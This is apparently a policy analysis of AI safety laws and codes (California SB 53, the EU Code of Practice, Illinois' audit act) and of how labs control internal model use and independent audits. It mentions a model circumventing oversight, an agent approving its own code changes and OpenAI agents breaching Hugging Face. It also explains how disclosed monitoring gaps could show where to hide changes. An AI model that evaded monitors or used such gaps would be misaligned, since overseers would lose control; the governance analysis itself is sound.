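California's SB 53 places its main duties on companies that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a company must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Four of its provisions bear on internal use and independent assessment:

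- The framework must describe how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight.
- It must describe how the company reviews risks and safeguards when deciding to use a model extensively inside the company.
- It must describe how the company uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards. The law does not set how often they must do so or what access they need.
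- The company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The default is every three months, but the company can set another reasonable schedule.

The summaries are confidential. The law also requires a company to publish a report when it releases a new model, but not when it makes a model available only to its own staff.

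SB 53 requires a lab to comply with the framework it publishes, so it can make the lab's own rules binding even though it does not require segregation of duties or an independent audit. If a lab commits in its framework to having two people approve every change to monitoring, breaking that commitment could violate the law. Unfortunately, this gives labs an incentive to publish only vague commitments, which leave the state less to enforce.

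The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary guidance for complying with the AI Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025) applies only to providers of the most advanced models. The chapter requires companies that sign to assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, but does not require a person to approve an agent's internal code changes.

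The Code is firmer than SB 53 on independent assessment. Appendix 3.5 requires outside evaluators to test the model, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A company is exempt if it can show that the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator. These evaluators examine the model's behaviour, which reveals little about who approves changes inside the lab.

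The Code does not require segregation of the four duties either. Its provisions on responsibility come closest, since one arrangement they accept is to have an executive who does not also run research or product development monitor risk management. That separates oversight from the business at the executive level, but an agent could still propose and approve the same change.

### What changed in 2026

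Illinois went further in July 2026 with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor must assess the company's internal controls as well as its compliance. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

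An earlier version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, set rules for the audit. The auditor could see all materials reasonably necessary for it, including unredacted copies of published documents. The auditor and the company could not have a financial interest in each other, and payment could not depend on the findings. The company could require the auditor to read sensitive material on company premises and could restrict note-taking.

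This does not make segregation of duties compulsory, but an auditor who found one agent both proposing and approving critical changes would have a place to report it. The audit will reveal more if auditors test the controls than if they only confirm that the company has written them down.

California passed two laws on AI auditing in September 2026. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). Neither law has yet led to an audit of any model, and the register does not have to be fully operating until January 1, 2029 (de Boer, *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*).

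A stronger Californian proposal, AB 1, followed on December 7, 2026, but it is not yet law. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) describes the bill, which would require developers to assess catastrophic risk before using a model internally and have the state assign evaluators to work inside the largest developers. Bauer-Kahan argues that it is unclear whether any incident of the past year, including the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, was serious enough for SB 53 to require a report.

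### How much a lab should disclose

Carlucci and colleagues argue that regulators should ask for operating figures as well as descriptions of controls. A framework's wording can stay the same while the number of pull requests per reviewer triples. Outsiders could see that change if the lab regularly reported its review workload, monitoring coverage, response times, the quality of sampled reviews, and the number and age of exceptions.

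The objection to publishing these figures is that they could help an attacker. A list of sandbox exceptions shows where the restrictions are weakest, and a low sampling rate for one part of the codebase shows where to hide a change. The figures might also reach a model, since public reports can end up in training data. Labs already treat gaps in their monitoring as sensitive and avoid revealing them to the models they monitor.

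Carlucci and colleagues propose publishing combined or redacted figures and giving the full data in confidence to a designated auditor. The auditor could be a national AI safety institute or a contractor.

A lab could decide what to publish by asking whether a figure would help someone choose where or when to attack. It could publish a total, such as "Reviewers caught 140 of 200 seeded defects this year", because that would help an attacker very little. Only the auditor should see the results broken down by team and type of defect, since those would make it much easier to choose a target.

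The weakness of confidential access is that the public has to trust an auditor whose evidence it cannot see. METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic in October 2026 had this problem. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, says California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating and assessing AI. For segregation of duties, the auditor should at least publish how it chose its samples, how many items it checked, how many failed and whether the lab's public figures match the confidential records. Readers could then do the sampling arithmetic themselves without learning which parts of the code the lab checks least.
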